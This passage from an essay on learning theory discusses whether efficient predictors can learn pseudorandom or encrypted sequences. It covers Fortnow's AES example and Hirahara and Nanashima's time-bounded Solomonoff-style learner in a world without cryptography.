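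A more serious problem is that an efficient model can be excellent even when there is no efficient way to find it. Fortnow's example uses a cipher such as AES, a widely used encryption standard that scrambles 128-bit blocks with a secret key. Suppose each training string is an encrypted block followed by the original block, always with the same key. A model with the key in its weights assigns equal probability to every possible first block, then decrypts the one it gets and predicts the second block perfectly. It encodes each string in 128 bits, whereas the uniform distribution needs 256.

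But a training process that found this model from examples would have learned to decrypt new messages without being given the key, which no efficient training process can do if the cipher is secure. So a model could compute the pattern in the cipher's second block, but efficient training could not find that model. The generator is different because its seed changes with every string, so no fixed set of weights could contain the seed.

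### Prediction in a world without cryptography

*Complexity-Theoretic Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2025) studies what would follow from the opposite assumption, under which secure generators can't exist. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it, and Kᵗ(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints it within t steps. The paper assumes that an efficient randomized algorithm can output, for every n-bit string x, a number between K(x) and Kᵗ(x) + O(log n).

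Such an algorithm would break the generator in the example. If the generator's program has 400 bits, then those bits and the seed together form a program of about 528 bits for any output. Fewer than one in a thousand coin-toss strings has a program shorter than 990 bits. A test that estimated complexity to within a few dozen bits could therefore easily distinguish outputs from coin tosses.

Under this assumption, Hirahara and Nanashima construct a learner for every sequence that some randomized program generates quickly enough. If the program has s bits and generates m strings, where m is at least on the order of s/(ε²δ), then on a randomly chosen round, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's forecast for the next string is within statistical distance ε of the true conditional distribution (Theorem 2.1). For a 1,000-bit program with ε and δ both 0.1, this requires about a million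 rounds, ignoring the constant factor.

The learner is a time-limited version of Solomonoff induction and, like it, gives more weight to shorter programs. Solomonoff induction gives the program that generated the data a weight of at least about 2^−s. The total excess code length of Solomonoff induction over all rounds is therefore on the order of s bits, so the average excess per round goes to zero as the number of rounds m grows. Solomonoff induction is uncomputable because K is uncomputable.

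With a time limit, the difficult step is sampling a continuation of everything seen so far. The known method can take exponentially long on strings whose shortest programs run slowly. Hirahara and Nanashima divide the past into blocks. Their learner gives the candidate programs all the earlier blocks as advice and requires the programs to reproduce only the part of the current block seen so far. This spreads the difficulty over many blocks, so the average block contributes only on the order of log t.

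The difficulty is still well above average on some rounds, which makes the learner's running time grow like a power of t^(1/δ), where δ is the allowed share of bad rounds. Halving δ squares this factor. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) report in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* a newer version whose running time is also polynomial in 1/δ, but it needs a longer sequence, on the order of n²s/(ε⁶δ⁵) up to logarithmic factors. For the 1,000-bit program and single-bit rounds, that is about 10^14 rounds instead of a million. It is open whether one learner can have both the faster running time and the shorter sequence.

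Given a long enough output from a single seed, such a learner would learn far more than the frequency of 1s. Once the early bits have determined the seed, the true probability that each later bit is 1 is either 0 or 1, and the learner's forecast would be close to it on most rounds. A forecast of 50% would then be poor, even though half the bits are still 1s.

Nobody knows whether either assumption is true. They are incompatible, but both could be false. The one about complexity would hold if every problem in NP were easy on average, a possibility that Russell Impagliazzo named Heuristica in 1995. Even if both assumptions are false, efficient prediction is possible for most randomly chosen programs if there are no one-way functions, according to earlier work that Hirahara and Nanashima describe. Goldberg and colleagues point out that if secure cryptography exists, as most cryptographers believe,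 no efficient learner can succeed on all polynomial-size circuits, even in a weak average sense. They add that this doesn't conflict with the success of machine learning in practice, because practical methods aren't guaranteed to succeed on all such circuits.

Frequencies would still be useful for slow computations in a world without cryptography. The learner receives the time limit t in advance, and its running time grows with t. Known methods for computing the digits of π at positions 10^n require far too large a t, so the theorem gives no faster way to forecast those digits. The sequence described earlier, in which a slow program keeps true and false balanced under every fast selection rule, doesn't depend on cryptography, so 50% remains the right forecast for predictors limited to those rules.
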